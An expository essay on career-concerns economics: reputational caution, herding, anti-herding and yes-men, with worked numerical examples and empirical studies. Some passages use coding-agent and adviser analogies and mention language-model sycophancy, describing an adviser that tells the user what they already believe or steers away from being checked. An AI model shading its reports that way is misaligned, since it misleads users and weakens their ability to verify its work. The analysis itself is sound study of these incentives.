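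For example, a film critic is equally likely to be good, judging films correctly 90 per cent of the time, or mediocre, judging correctly 60 per cent of the time. A film by an unknown director has a 40 per cent chance of being worth seeing. The critic likes it, which raises that chance to 67 per cent. Readers assume the critic is honest, and will go only if they think the film is more likely than not to be worth seeing.

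A critic believes a film is probably good, but readers have doubts about it. If the critic praises the film, readers see it and judge for themselves. The critic's reputation, meaning the probability readers assign to the critic being good, rises from 50 to 60 per cent if they agree with the review and falls to 20 per cent if they don't, for an average of about 47 per cent. If the critic pans the film, nobody sees it. Because readers already had doubts, they put the chance that the review is right at 82 per cent, and the critic's reputation rises to about 53 per cent. The critic therefore does better by panning the film. If readers were certain to discover the film's quality, panning it would lower the critic's expected reputation to 33 per cent.

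If film quality always became known, this critic could be honest about any film whose prior chance of being good was between 25 and 75 per cent. When a bad review can keep everyone away, that range shrinks to between 50 and 75 per cent, and little-known directors miss out on honest praise they might have received. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry.

They also find that a better reputation can make an adviser less credible. Suppose readers will see any film with at least a 25 per cent chance of being good. If a critic who is right 65 per cent of the time pans an unknown director's film, its chance of being good falls to 26 per cent. Readers still go and learn whether the critic was right, so the critic may as well be honest. A bad review from a critic who is right 75 per cent of the time can lower the chance to 18 per cent, which keeps readers away and lets the critic avoid being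 tested. A competing critic can reduce the problem if their praise might bring in an audience despite the first critic's bad review.

Hiring an outside consultant may not make a manager less conservative, because the consultant has a reputation to protect too. This caution can arise even when nobody is risk-averse. A coding agent that advises a user to leave an old module alone is, like a critic, hard to prove wrong, because the user never sees how the rewrite would have turned out.

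### Bold newcomers and stubborn veterans

If uncertainty about ability causes caution, people at the start of their careers should be the most cautious. Holmström thought firms did see younger managers in particular as too averse to risk. In one of Hermalin and Weisbach's models, managers choose safer projects with lower returns when employers know less about the managers' ability.

In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) predict nearly the reverse. Their manager invests in a project while receiving new information over time, and wants to look like a fast learner. Someone with good private information should respond to it strongly, so a large early investment looks like a sign of ability, and the manager exaggerates what they know. Later, a large change of plan would suggest that the earlier information had been poor, so the manager becomes too conservative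 and sticks with old investments when new information says they should change.

Holmström's manager is conservative because he fears what a project's outcome will reveal about his ability, whereas an experienced manager in Prendergast and Stole's model fears what a change of mind will reveal before any outcome arrives. They relate this reluctance to change course to cognitive dissonance reduction, the tendency to explain away evidence that conflicts with one's earlier choices. Their manager behaves this way even without that bias, because an evaluator treats changes of plan as evidence about his ability. They also stress that the result does not depend on whether rewards rise more or less steeply at high reputations.

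Both theories can be right about different decisions. In Prendergast and Stole's model, a newcomer can impress people by the size of an investment. In Holmström's, investing does not in itself improve a manager's reputation, because talented and untalented managers receive equally promising projects. A newcomer might therefore make bold forecasts and still avoid a project whose failure would be easy to see.

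Field evidence on career stage doesn't settle whether concern for reputation makes executives cautious. Dechow and Sloan (1991), whose work Hermalin and Weisbach review, found that executives were less inclined to invest in research and development near the end of their careers. If fear for their reputation had made them cautious, they should have become bolder as they had less of a career left to protect. But Dechow and Sloan attribute the pattern to bonuses tied to current profits, which give departing executives little reason to pay for research that will benefit the firm after they leave.

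### When reputation makes agents bold

Holmström acknowledged that other assumptions, including ones about the shape of rewards, would weaken or reverse his result. Suppose that, as in the earlier promotion example, pay rises faster once reputation passes a certain point, with each percentage point worth $1,000 up to 50 and $3,000 above that. The revealing project then leads to a wage of $100,000 after success and $25,000 after failure, or $70,000 on average, compared with $50,000 for doing nothing. Such rewards are convex, meaning that each further gain in reputation is worth more than the last. A manager who is indifferent to risk will want to be tested under them, and a mildly risk-averse manager may too.

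Private knowledge of ability has a similar effect. Managers who know they are talented expect the revealing project to raise their reputation from 50 to about 58 per cent, so they volunteer for it. Those who know they are untalented expect the project to lower their reputation to about 42 per cent. But employers who expect talented managers to volunteer will take a refusal as a bad sign, which pushes weak managers to invest too. In a version of the film-critic model where critics know their own ability, Camara and Dupuis find that good critics can always be honest and only weak ones distort their reviews.

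The prediction of caution also depends on whether ability means carrying out projects well or choosing the right ones. Hermalin and Weisbach find it hard to reconcile paralysis with the praise given to innovative executives such as Steve Jobs. They offer a model in which able managers are better at choosing, and managers may be reckless or paralysed depending on how their evaluators, the shareholders, interpret inaction. One of two projects earns 1 and the other loses 2. Suppose an able manager picks the right one 80 per cent of the time and an unable one can only guess. The unable manager would lose 0.5 on average, so shareholders would rather they did nothing. But if shareholders take inaction as proof that a manager is unable, a manager they initially thought had a 50 per cent chance of being able would still be given a 29 per cent chance after a failure, and none after doing nothing.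 Unable managers therefore gamble with the firm's money. If shareholders instead expect everyone to hold back and regard anyone who acts as unable, nobody acts.

Caruana and Celentani (2002), in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, present a single model in which managers may invest too much or too little. Good managers can foresee which projects will succeed, bad managers cannot, and each manager learns which kind they are from their first project. Because the average project is profitable, a bad manager ought to invest. But a good manager never backs a failure, so a bad manager who invests risks exposure, while one who declines can pass for a good one who foresaw failure. In equilibrium, managers with a poor initial reputation invest too much, those with a middling one invest too little, and those with a good one invest efficiently.

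In Caruana and Celentani's model, paying managers according to results only partly corrects the errors. A firm may have to pay generously after poor results to get a manager to make a sound investment that could damage their career, so the bonus for success that works in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model is not always the right remedy. Caruana and Celentani suggest that the need to pay after poor results may be one reason for "golden parachutes", the large payments that some executives receive when they lose their jobs.

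## Why agents judged on ability copy one another

Zwiebel's average manager keeps to the industry standard because it lets the board measure ability more accurately. Managers may also follow their peers because disagreement itself looks bad. If two managers study the same investment and reach opposite conclusions, one of them must be wrong, and an evaluator may begin to doubt both. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about this can rationally copy others' investment decisions and ignore substantial information of their own. Economists call this reputational herding, in which an agent goes against its own information to look able, copying agents who acted earlier rather than the evaluator.

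### Two managers and a shared mistake

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest in the same kind of project, which may be good or bad. The follower sees the leader's choice before deciding. Each manager also has a private signal about the project, either favourable or unfavourable. An able manager's signal is informative and a weak manager's is noise, but neither manager knows whether they are able. After everyone learns whether the project was good, the labour market judges each manager by that outcome and by both managers' choices. The managers care only about their resulting reputations.

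The argument depends on able managers tending to make the same mistakes. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, explains that able managers observe parts of the same truth, while weak managers observe unrelated noise. Sometimes that truth misleads the able managers together. For example, they might all see the same strong sales figures just before a collapse in prices that nobody could have foreseen. Because weak managers tend to be wrong alone, the market has a reason to excuse a mistake that several managers made. Scharfstein and Stein called this sharing the blame.

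Suppose half of all managers are able and the project is equally likely to be good or bad. An able manager's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and a weak manager's 50 per cent, and two able managers always receive the same signal. The follower starts with a reputation of 50 per cent. If the market takes each manager's choice as an honest report of their signal, Bayes' rule gives the follower these new reputations.

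| | Follower was right | Follower was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the leader | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the leader | 53% | 13% |

Agreement helps the follower whether the choice was right or wrong. A lone mistake is so damaging because two able managers would never disagree in this example. When the follower alone is wrong, the market knows that at least one of the two is weak, and the mistake suggests that it is the follower.

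If the leader invests and the follower's signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out, so the follower thinks the project equally likely to be good or bad. Investing gives the follower an expected reputation of about 56 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for declining. A follower with a favourable signal invests too, so the leader's choice alone decides what the follower does.

The market can work this out, so it learns nothing about the follower, whose reputation stays at 50 per cent. The follower still can't safely decline, because the market would infer an unfavourable signal. The firm doesn't get the second opinion it hired the follower to give.

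### Copying without shared mistakes

Scharfstein and Stein believed that reputational herding required able managers to make correlated mistakes. If managers' signals are independent given the project's true quality, agreeing with the leader no longer helps the follower. The follower's reputation rises to 61.5 per cent after a correct choice and falls to 28.6 per cent after a wrong one, whatever the leader did. A follower whose signal contradicts the leader's thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad, so they expect a reputation of 45 per cent from either choice and lose nothing by acting on their own signal.

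Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this tie holds only at a particular prior probability that the project is good. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that able and weak managers are equally likely to receive a favourable signal, so a manager learns nothing about their own ability from the signal. That assumption is true only at that prior, which is 0.5 in the example. At other priors, the follower herds at least some of the time even if signals are independent.

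In a version of the example with a prior of 0.6, independent signals and everything else unchanged, the average manager's signal is right 65 per cent of the time. A favourable signal raises the leader's belief that the project is good to 0.74, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.45. The leader wants to be right and so follows the signal.

If the leader invests, the follower can infer the favourable signal and starts from 0.74. An unfavourable signal of the follower's own then cancels the leader's and returns the belief to 0.6. If the market expects honesty, the follower's expected reputation is

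investing: 0.6 × 0.615 + 0.4 × 0.286 = 0.48

declining: 0.4 × 0.615 + 0.6 × 0.286 = 0.42.

The follower therefore invests against their own signal. Suppose a good project earns the firm 1 and a bad one loses it 2. If the follower believes the project has a 0.6 chance of being good, investing loses the firm an average of 0.2 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2). The firm wants to invest only if that chance is at least two-thirds, but the follower wants to invest if it is above a half, because the market rewards being right regardless of how much money a mistake loses. After a leader invests, a follower who used their own signal would earn the firm 0.29 on average, while one who always copies earns it 0.21.

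In this version, the market does not reward agreement itself. If the leader had declined, a follower with a favourable signal would also have reached a belief of 0.6 and would have invested anyway. The follower copies an investing leader only because the leader's choice is evidence that the project is good. When able managers' mistakes are also correlated, the market rewards agreement itself, which gives the follower a second reason to copy.

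In the example, the follower copies an investing leader when the prior is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.65. Above 0.65, even the leader would ignore an unfavourable signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that in a long enough sequence of managers with independent signals, herding eventually begins whatever the prior. They regard their correction as a strength of the theory because researchers can now explain the observed correlation in security analysts' errors without assuming a common unpredictable shock.

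### Copying because others know something

People with no reputation to protect may still copy one another, because other people's choices are evidence. Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published models of this in 1992. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, define an informational cascade as a situation in which someone has learned so much from observing others that their action no longer depends on their own signal.

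The last example can also show how the two kinds of copying differ. An investor using their own money, in place of the manager who follows, would have the same unfavourable signal and so the same belief of 0.6 that the project is good. If a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 1, the investor expects to gain 0.2 and invests despite the signal, which is an informational cascade. If a bad project loses 2, the investor expects to lose 0.2 and declines. The manager copies the leader in both cases. A large enough share of the profits would stop the manager from copying when a bad project loses 2, but it would not end the cascade, because an investor in a cascade already keeps all the profit.

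Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the two theories predict the same behaviour when gains and losses are equal and signals are independent, but that in general either kind of herding can occur without the other. They also describe a case in which only reputation could cause herding. Suppose two managers consider unrelated projects, so the follower learns nothing about their own project from the leader's choice. The follower might still copy the leader if able managers tended to receive the same signals, because agreement would then suggest ability. But Ottaviani and Sørensen see no clear reason why signals about unrelated projects would be correlated in this way.

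Both kinds of herding waste information. Once the follower copies regardless of their own signal, a third person learns nothing from the follower's choice, faces the same decision and copies too. Even if a hundred people invested after the leader, the chance that the project is good would still be 74 per cent. About a quarter of such runs would therefore be mistakes, although the hundred signals combined would almost certainly have identified the better choice.

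Hirshleifer and Teoh stress that cascades are fragile because everyone knows how little evidence supports them. In the example, a single unfavourable public report, no more reliable than one manager's signal, would bring the shared belief back to 0.6, and people would again act on their own information. More public information doesn't always improve decisions, though, because it can also lead people to start copying sooner, so that fewer private signals influence the choice they settle on.

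### When disagreement looks able

The managers in these examples know no more about their own ability than the market does. People who have good reason to think they're able may want to show it by contradicting others. Economists call this anti-herding, and Ottaviani and Sørensen trace the point to Trueman's 1994 work on analysts' forecasts. In one version of their model, signals are independent and managers know exactly how able they are. Able managers then report their signals honestly, and herding can't occur.

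Most people know their own ability only roughly. In Avery and Chevalier's (1999) model, which Ottaviani and Sørensen extend, each manager gets a private hint about their own ability, so some learn that they are promising and others that they are not. Suppose again that half of all managers are able, that the prior is 0.5, and that able managers always share the same signal. A promising follower can gain by contradicting the leader only if promising managers are more than 67 per cent likely to be able. If the chance is lower, every follower copies.

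Above that threshold, promising followers with contrary signals disagree openly, and disagreement becomes a sign of confidence. Some unpromising followers then disagree too, to pass for promising ones, and their bad decisions hurt the firm. With independent signals, the threshold falls to about 55 per cent. So when promising managers have between a 55 and a 67 per cent chance of being able, whether a follower copies depends on whether mistakes are correlated.

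*Herding and Anti-Herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001) explains anti-herding by competition between experts. If being the only expert the market thinks able is valuable enough, the second expert to speak contradicts the first. In the model of *Anti-Herding and Strategic Consultation* (Levy, 2004), decision makers know more about their own ability than the evaluator does. They go against public information too often, because relying on it would make them look as if they needed it.

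People are most likely to copy one another when they are unsure of their own ability and work in a market with room for many competent people. They are more likely to contradict one another if they already know that they are good, or if only the best will get the next job. Avery and Chevalier suggested that managers become bolder with age because they learn about their own ability. Prendergast and Stole predicted the opposite, that newcomers are bold and veterans are stubborn, so comparing younger and older people can help to choose between the theories.

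### Fund managers who stay close to the average

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see what people chose but rarely the private information they ignored, so they can't observe herding directly. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, asked whether unusual choices put managers' jobs at risk, and whether the managers most at risk avoid such choices. They followed 453 managers of American share funds from 1992 to 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if the manager lost a fund and was not managing more money the next year, which happened in 15.5 per cent of cases.

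A bad year raised the chance of termination more for younger managers, as career-concerns models predict. If a manager of average age, about 44, did ten percentage points worse than the average manager, the chance of termination rose by about 7 points. For a manager ten years younger, it rose by 14.

Chevalier and Ellison then compared managers with similar returns but different portfolios. One of their measures of boldness was how far a fund's allocation across ten industries differed from the average for funds of its type. The table shows the estimated rise in the chance of termination, in percentage points, for a manager one standard deviation bolder by this measure.

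| Manager's age | Fund trailed the market | Fund beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 45 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

The estimates for managers who trailed the market are statistically distinguishable from zero. They fit the idea of shared blame, because failing with an unconventional portfolio hurt a manager's career more than failing by the same amount with a conventional one. The estimates for managers who beat the market are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

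Younger managers also behaved more conventionally. A manager ten years younger than average departed about 11 per cent less from the typical mix of industries. The difference was 11 or 12 per cent on two other measures, which compared how strongly funds moved with the market and how much risk they took that was unrelated to it. Chevalier and Ellison conclude that the results support Scharfstein and Stein, Zwiebel, and Avery and Chevalier, and fit less well with Prendergast and Stole's prediction that newcomers act boldly. They suggest that young fund managers, unlike the managers in Prendergast and Stole's model, may not yet know how good they are.

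The penalty for unusual portfolios may have little to do with ability, however. A company that sells a "growth" fund has more or less promised its customers a style of investing, and they may be upset if the manager does something else. Jeff Vinik left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after the press criticized him for concentrating on technology stocks and then moving into cash and bonds, although his overall record was outstanding. Chevalier and Ellison also find some evidence that replacing a manager who has done badly roughly halves the outflow of customers' money that follows poor performance. A fund company might therefore dismiss managers to please investors even if it didn't believe in stock-picking ability.

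Young managers may also have stayed close to the average out of caution. For managers under 45, each percentage point by which a fund trailed the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, while each point by which it beat the market lowered that chance by only about 0.3 points. An even bet between beating and trailing the market by ten points therefore raised the chance of termination by about 7 points on average. Those odds would have given young managers good reason to take fewer risks even if nobody had compared their portfolios.

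The study gives fairly strong evidence that unconventional choices endangered young managers' jobs and that young managers made fewer of them. It doesn't establish that they held private information and suppressed it, which reputational herding requires. Younger managers may have had less information of their own, so it would have made sense for them to rely more on what others were doing.

### Analysts and economic forecasters

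Forecasts are in one way better evidence than portfolios, because researchers can check each one against the actual result. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied analysts who predict companies' profits. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when the researchers allowed for accuracy. Their 1998 working paper found that older analysts departed further from the consensus than younger ones and were more likely to forecast earlier. A young analyst who waits can see what others have forecast, just as the follower sees the leader's choice.

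The strongest part of this evidence is that analysts face a penalty for bold forecasts even when they are as accurate as their peers. An analyst who copied only because other people's forecasts were informative would have no reason to fear that penalty. The age pattern alone is weaker evidence, since experienced analysts may depart from the consensus because they know more. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more common among experienced analysts, those at larger brokerages and those who had been more accurate in the past. They consider this consistent with career concerns. But analysts with a record of accuracy probably have better information, which would justify bolder forecasts even if nobody cared about reputation.

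Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economic forecasters also become more radical and less accurate as they grow older and more established. An earlier version of the study, described in the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models, whose predictions for the coming year appeared in *Business Week* between 1971 and 1992. For every ten years of additional experience, an economist's forecast of economic growth lay 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus, and growth is often only 2 or 3 per cent a year.

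The loss of accuracy makes it hard to argue that the older forecasters knew more. But the result is better evidence that established forecasters distort their forecasts than that new ones herd. A young economist who stays near the consensus may only be trying to be right, since the consensus is usually more accurate than any individual forecast.

Fear for one's reputation may not explain the age pattern either. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, and most of the increase came from 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names. Lamont argued that owners want publicity more than employees do and that radical forecasts attract it. On this account, forecasters still sought a reputation, but by standing out, much as Effinger and Polborn's experts do.

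The pattern also did not appear in another survey. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test with data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found results that contradict Lamont's. It attributes the conflict to a difference in how the two surveys work, and proposes a more general theory of forecasting that accounts for both sets of results. Publicity is a plausible explanation, because *Business Week* printed forecasters' names beside their predictions, whereas the Philadelphia survey keeps individual forecasts anonymous, so forecasters can't become famous by making radical forecasts there.

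## Why agents agree with the person who judges them

The followers in the last section copied colleagues who had acted before them. An agent may also shift its report towards what its evaluator already believes, because the evaluator judges the report by that belief. This is called the yes-man effect. One explanation is based on how supervisors pay for information they can't check, and it would hold even if everyone knew exactly how able the worker was. Another is based on what disagreeing with the evaluator suggests about the worker's ability, so it belongs to the theory of career concerns.

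### Paying for agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that use subjective evaluation, in which a supervisor's judgement replaces an objective measure of performance. The economist Robin Hanson describes the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A supervisor needs to estimate some quantity and asks a worker to study it. The harder the worker studies, the more accurate the worker's estimate. The supervisor also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the supervisor can compare the worker's report only with that rougher estimate, and so pays the worker more the closer the two are.

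Suppose a worker has to estimate how many days a software rewrite will take. The supervisor's own estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20 days. A worker who studies the code carefully has a typical error of 10 days, and one who only skims it has a typical error of 30. The supervisor deducts pay in proportion to the square of the gap between the worker's report and the supervisor's estimate. That gap is typically 22 days for a careful worker and 36 for a careless one, so careful workers lose less pay, even though the supervisor's estimate is worse than theirs. A worker with no idea what the supervisor thinks also has good reason to be honest, because their own finding is their best guess at the supervisor's estimate.

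The worker's report becomes distorted when the worker can learn something about the supervisor's opinion. Suppose a careful study suggests the rewrite will take 100 days, but a remark in a meeting suggests that the supervisor expects about 120. The study and the remark each predict the supervisor's estimate with a typical error of 22 days, so the worker's best guess at that estimate is halfway between them, and the worker reports 110. The remark is weaker evidence of how long the rewrite will take, and would justify moving only to 102.

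A supervisor who expects this shading can try to reverse it, but only roughly. If the supervisor's estimate is really 130 days, they can double the report to get 220 and subtract their own estimate, which gives 90 days instead of the 100 the worker found. The result is ten days too low because the worker misjudged the supervisor's estimate by the same amount, and the supervisor has no way of knowing that.

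### Effort or honesty

The next table shows how accurate the supervisor's final estimate is when they combine the worker's report with their own view as well as possible. The accurate hint has a typical error of 10 days instead of 22.

| Worker's behaviour | Typical error of the supervisor's final estimate |
|---|---|
| No report | 20 days |
| Careless but honest | 16.6 days |
| Careful, shades towards a rough hint | 15.5 days |
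| Careful, shades towards an accurate hint | 18.6 days |
| Careful and honest | 8.9 days |

A worker on a flat salary has no reason to slant the report or to study the code. Paying for agreement makes the worker study the code carefully, but the worker then slants the report toward the supervisor's view, and much of what the study found is lost. When the worker's hint of that view is rough, paying for agreement improves on the flat salary by only about a day, and the supervisor has to compensate the worker for the extra effort. When the hint is accurate, the supervisor learns more from a careless worker on a flat salary than from a careful one paid for agreement. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to avoid incentive contracts altogether to keep their workers honest.

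Hints also make effort harder to motivate, because a worker who has only skimmed the code can rely on the hint instead. In the example, even the rough hint means the deductions must be about seven times as steep to give the worker the same reason to study.

Prendergast finds that these losses arise even when workers are indifferent to risk, and that the desire to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralized. The example suggests one reason for the centralization. With a careful and honest worker, the supervisor's own estimate would get a weight of only 20 per cent in the final figure, but that weight rises to 60 per cent if the worker shifts their report towards the rough hint.

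Competition between workers can also lead them to agree too much with preconceived notions. Nyman and Cummins study this in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, where employees gather information for an investment decision and compete for a prize. The firm may respond by removing the prize, in which case nobody gathers information, or the prize and the effort may both rise above their efficient levels.

A worker whose ability is known exactly and who retires next week would shade the report just as much, because the payment depends on the gap between the worker's report and the supervisor's own estimate. Later accounts sometimes confuse this incentive with career concerns. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a paper on how organizations distort information, says the worker in Prendergast's theory fears that a supervisor who hears an unwelcome conclusion will doubt the worker's competence. That fear is realistic,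 but it is a career concern, and the basic model produces yes-men without it.

### A contract that restores honesty

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply to Prendergast in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, arguing that firms do not have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that the worker both works and tells the truth under optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts. The firm then does as well as it would if it could observe the worker's effort and information directly.

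A contract with this property is easy to construct for the software rewrite. The supervisor asks the worker what the study found and what the worker has heard about the supervisor's opinion. The supervisor then uses the average of the two numbers to predict the supervisor's own estimate, and pays the worker according to how close the prediction comes. The worker reports 100 and 120, and the supervisor averages them to 110, the number the worker would otherwise have reported as the finding. Lying about the 100 would gain the worker nothing, and careful study still improves the prediction. The supervisor gets the undistorted finding, and the typical error of the final estimate falls to 8.9 days.

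This contract needs several things that an ordinary workplace may lack. The supervisor must know how accurate the study and the hint are, or the average will be wrong and the worker will again have a reason to adjust the numbers. The supervisor must also form an estimate in advance and stick to it, even though they could save on wages by later claiming to have expected something else. The worker must tolerate steep deductions that depend partly on luck. The worker must also prefer honesty when lying pays the same, since reporting 90 and 130 would earn as much as reporting 100 and 120.

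So pay for agreement produces yes-men when the worker reports a single number and the supervisor rewards its closeness to their own, but it doesn't always produce them. Informal judgements of staff are probably more like this arrangement than like an integrity contract.

### Supervisors who announce their opinions

Hanson admires Prendergast's paper but thinks it misses a key feature of real yes-men: the supervisors they surround typically make their opinions clear and encourage their staff to talk to one another. In the model, by contrast, a supervisor who reveals an estimate before the work begins loses all power to encourage effort, because the worker can repeat it and collect full pay without studying anything. The supervisor should therefore hide their opinion until the last possible moment. A supervisor who rewards workers for agreeing with one another should also keep them apart, unless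 teamwork is too valuable to give up.

Hanson suggests that supervisors may want agreement because displaying their subordinates' full cooperation shows dominance, or because their own superiors judge them in the same way. A senior manager who finds that a supervisor and their staff disagree may conclude that the supervisor is a fool, so the supervisor makes sure the staff know what to say. The supervisor also has to appear to welcome independent views, since openly demanding agreement would look incompetent too.

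The theory of favouritism gives the second explanation some support. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, consider how a firm might stop supervisors from rewarding the workers they like. The firm could monitor supervisors' decisions directly, but this creates yes-men, among other problems. They argue that firms therefore rely on indirect methods, such as making pay less sensitive to performance, allocating rewards by bureaucratic rules, and attaching wages to jobs.

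Hanson's objection leaves the model's logic intact but limits what it can explain. The model applies best where supervisors don't share their opinions and workers have to guess them. A supervisor may also speak first for the more innocent reason that the worker needs the information. A user who asks a coding agent to fix a billing program will usually mention where they think the fault is, because that can save time, but this also tells the agent which answer they expect.

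### When agreement looks able

An agent can also gain from agreeing when no contract or supervisor rewards agreement itself. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, argue that news organizations slant their reports towards what their audiences already believe because audiences are unsure how good each source is. If people have sound reasons to expect a certain fact, an accurate source will usually report it, so a source that contradicts them is more likely to be a poor one. A rational audience therefore thinks less of that source, and a source that wants a reputation for quality has a reason to say what people expect.

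Suppose the user of the billing program thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the fault is in module A and a 40 per cent chance that it is in module B. The user consults an adviser. Half of all advisers are able and identify the right module 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are right half the time. The adviser doesn't know which kind they are.

If the user takes the advice as honest, an able adviser will say A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and a weak one with probability 0.5. The adviser's reputation is then

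after saying A: 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.50) = 0.54

after saying B: 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.50) = 0.46.

The user is reasoning correctly here. Advisers who say B are weak more often than advisers who say A, because guessing produces surprising answers more often than skill does.

Now take an adviser whose evidence points to B. Given the user's sound reasons for suspecting A, the adviser thinks B is about 61 per cent likely. But if nobody will ever check, saying A gives the adviser a reputation of 0.54 and saying B only 0.46, so the adviser says A. Once the user expects every adviser to do this, saying A leaves the adviser's reputation at 0.5, while saying B would still lower it to 0.46, as with Scharfstein and Stein's follower. The user would have found the right module 70 per cent of the time by following honest advice, but finds it 60 per cent of the time by relying on their own opinion.

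### How much checking makes honesty pay

Verification, meaning that the evaluator later learns whether the report was correct, changes the adviser's incentives. If the user finds out where the fault was, the adviser's reputation rises to 0.64 for a correct report and falls to 0.17 for a wrong one, whichever module they named. The table gives the expected reputation of an adviser whose evidence points to B.

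| | Never checked | Always checked |
|---|---|---|
| Says A | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Says B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With certain verification, honesty wins easily, because the adviser believes that A is probably wrong. If the user checks only some of the time, honesty becomes the better choice once the probability of a check exceeds

(0.5370 − 0.4565) / (0.5370 − 0.3530), or about 44 per cent.

As the bottom row shows, an adviser who honestly says B expects a reputation of 0.46 with or without a check, because the chance of being proved right offsets the risk of being proved wrong. Shading becomes less attractive only if the adviser expects a possible check after saying A. A user who investigates surprising advice but accepts advice that confirms their suspicion therefore does nothing to encourage honesty, however thorough the investigations are. Users may well be tempted to check this way, because advice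 they already agree with seems to need less checking.

The amount of checking required rises quickly with the user's confidence in A.

| User's belief in A | Reputation after saying A, unchecked | Reputation after saying B, unchecked | Probability of a check at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 21% |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 44% |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 69% |
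| 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.34 | none is enough |

### When the evaluator is already confident

At a prior of 0.8, checking every report still fails to make the adviser honest. An adviser whose evidence points to B knows that their evidence is right only 70 per cent of the time on average and that the user had strong reasons to suspect A, so they still think A is 63 per cent likely. If the user always checks, saying A gives an expected reputation of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for saying B. Checking fails above a prior of 0.7, the average accuracy of an adviser, because an adviser who wants to be right will then side with the user whatever their own evidence suggests. The follower in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model copied an investing leader for the same reason, even though the market always learned how the project turned out.

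This does no harm if the user only has to decide which module to open first, since A would be the better choice even after honest advice. It does harm when the user needs to know how likely A is to be right. An honest report of B would have lowered their confidence in A from 80 to 63 per cent, which might be enough to delay an expensive rewrite. If two advisers independently found evidence for B, both would still report A, although honest reports would have made B the more likely answer, at 58 per cent.

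This result depends on the adviser accepting that the user's confidence has a sound basis. Suppose the user is 80 per cent sure of A for no good reason, and the adviser, knowing this, considers the two modules equally likely before looking at the code. After seeing evidence for B, the adviser is 70 per cent sure of B. Without checks the adviser will still say A, because the user judges the advice by their own opinion. But checking about 57 per cent of reports is now enough to make honesty the adviser's better choice. Checks can therefore stop the adviser from agreeing with an unfounded opinion, even when they could not do so if the opinion were well founded.

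Advisers who know their own ability may instead contradict the user to show that ability, as in the anti-herding models. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, use this motive to explain why some people in an organization defy instructions. In their account, others follow instructions against their own evidence because an instruction itself contains information. A commenter on Hanson's post reported that disagreeing with management was more fashionable than agreeing where they had worked, partly because engineers wanted to look cleverer than their bosses.

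### Agreeing in order to be liked

People also agree with their superiors to be liked, which social psychologists call ingratiation. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, the evaluator wants only accurate information and places no value on agreement itself. An evaluator who enjoys agreement will reward it even on a question of taste, where neither party can be right. This distinction also matters for sycophancy in language models, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

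Advisers can also give agreeable advice because they want a proposal accepted, even if they don't care about their reputation. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows how good several projects are and largely shares the decision maker's preferences, but places no value on rejecting them all and so wants one to go ahead. The adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better to the decision maker, even though another would be better for both of them.

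*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) reports an experiment designed to measure both ingratiation and the rewards for it. In Lyon, 500 students each rated a naive painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and legal status for illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. They then played in groups of one manager and three workers. Each worker answered two general-knowledge questions. The manager then chose one worker to receive 10 points, and the other two received 5. The manager earned a fixed 12 points and could look at the workers' scores, their opinions on one of the topics, or both.

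In one version of the game, workers saw the manager's opinion and could change their own before the manager saw it. When the two opinions differed at first, workers moved closer to the manager's in 56.6 per cent of cases and matched it exactly in 11.2 per cent. Some workers may have liked conforming, so the experimenters ran another version in which a random draw decided who got the 10 points. Workers then moved closer in only 31.6 per cent of cases and matched exactly in 4.6 per cent. The difference of 25 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of how often workers moved closer to the manager's opinion in the hope of a reward.

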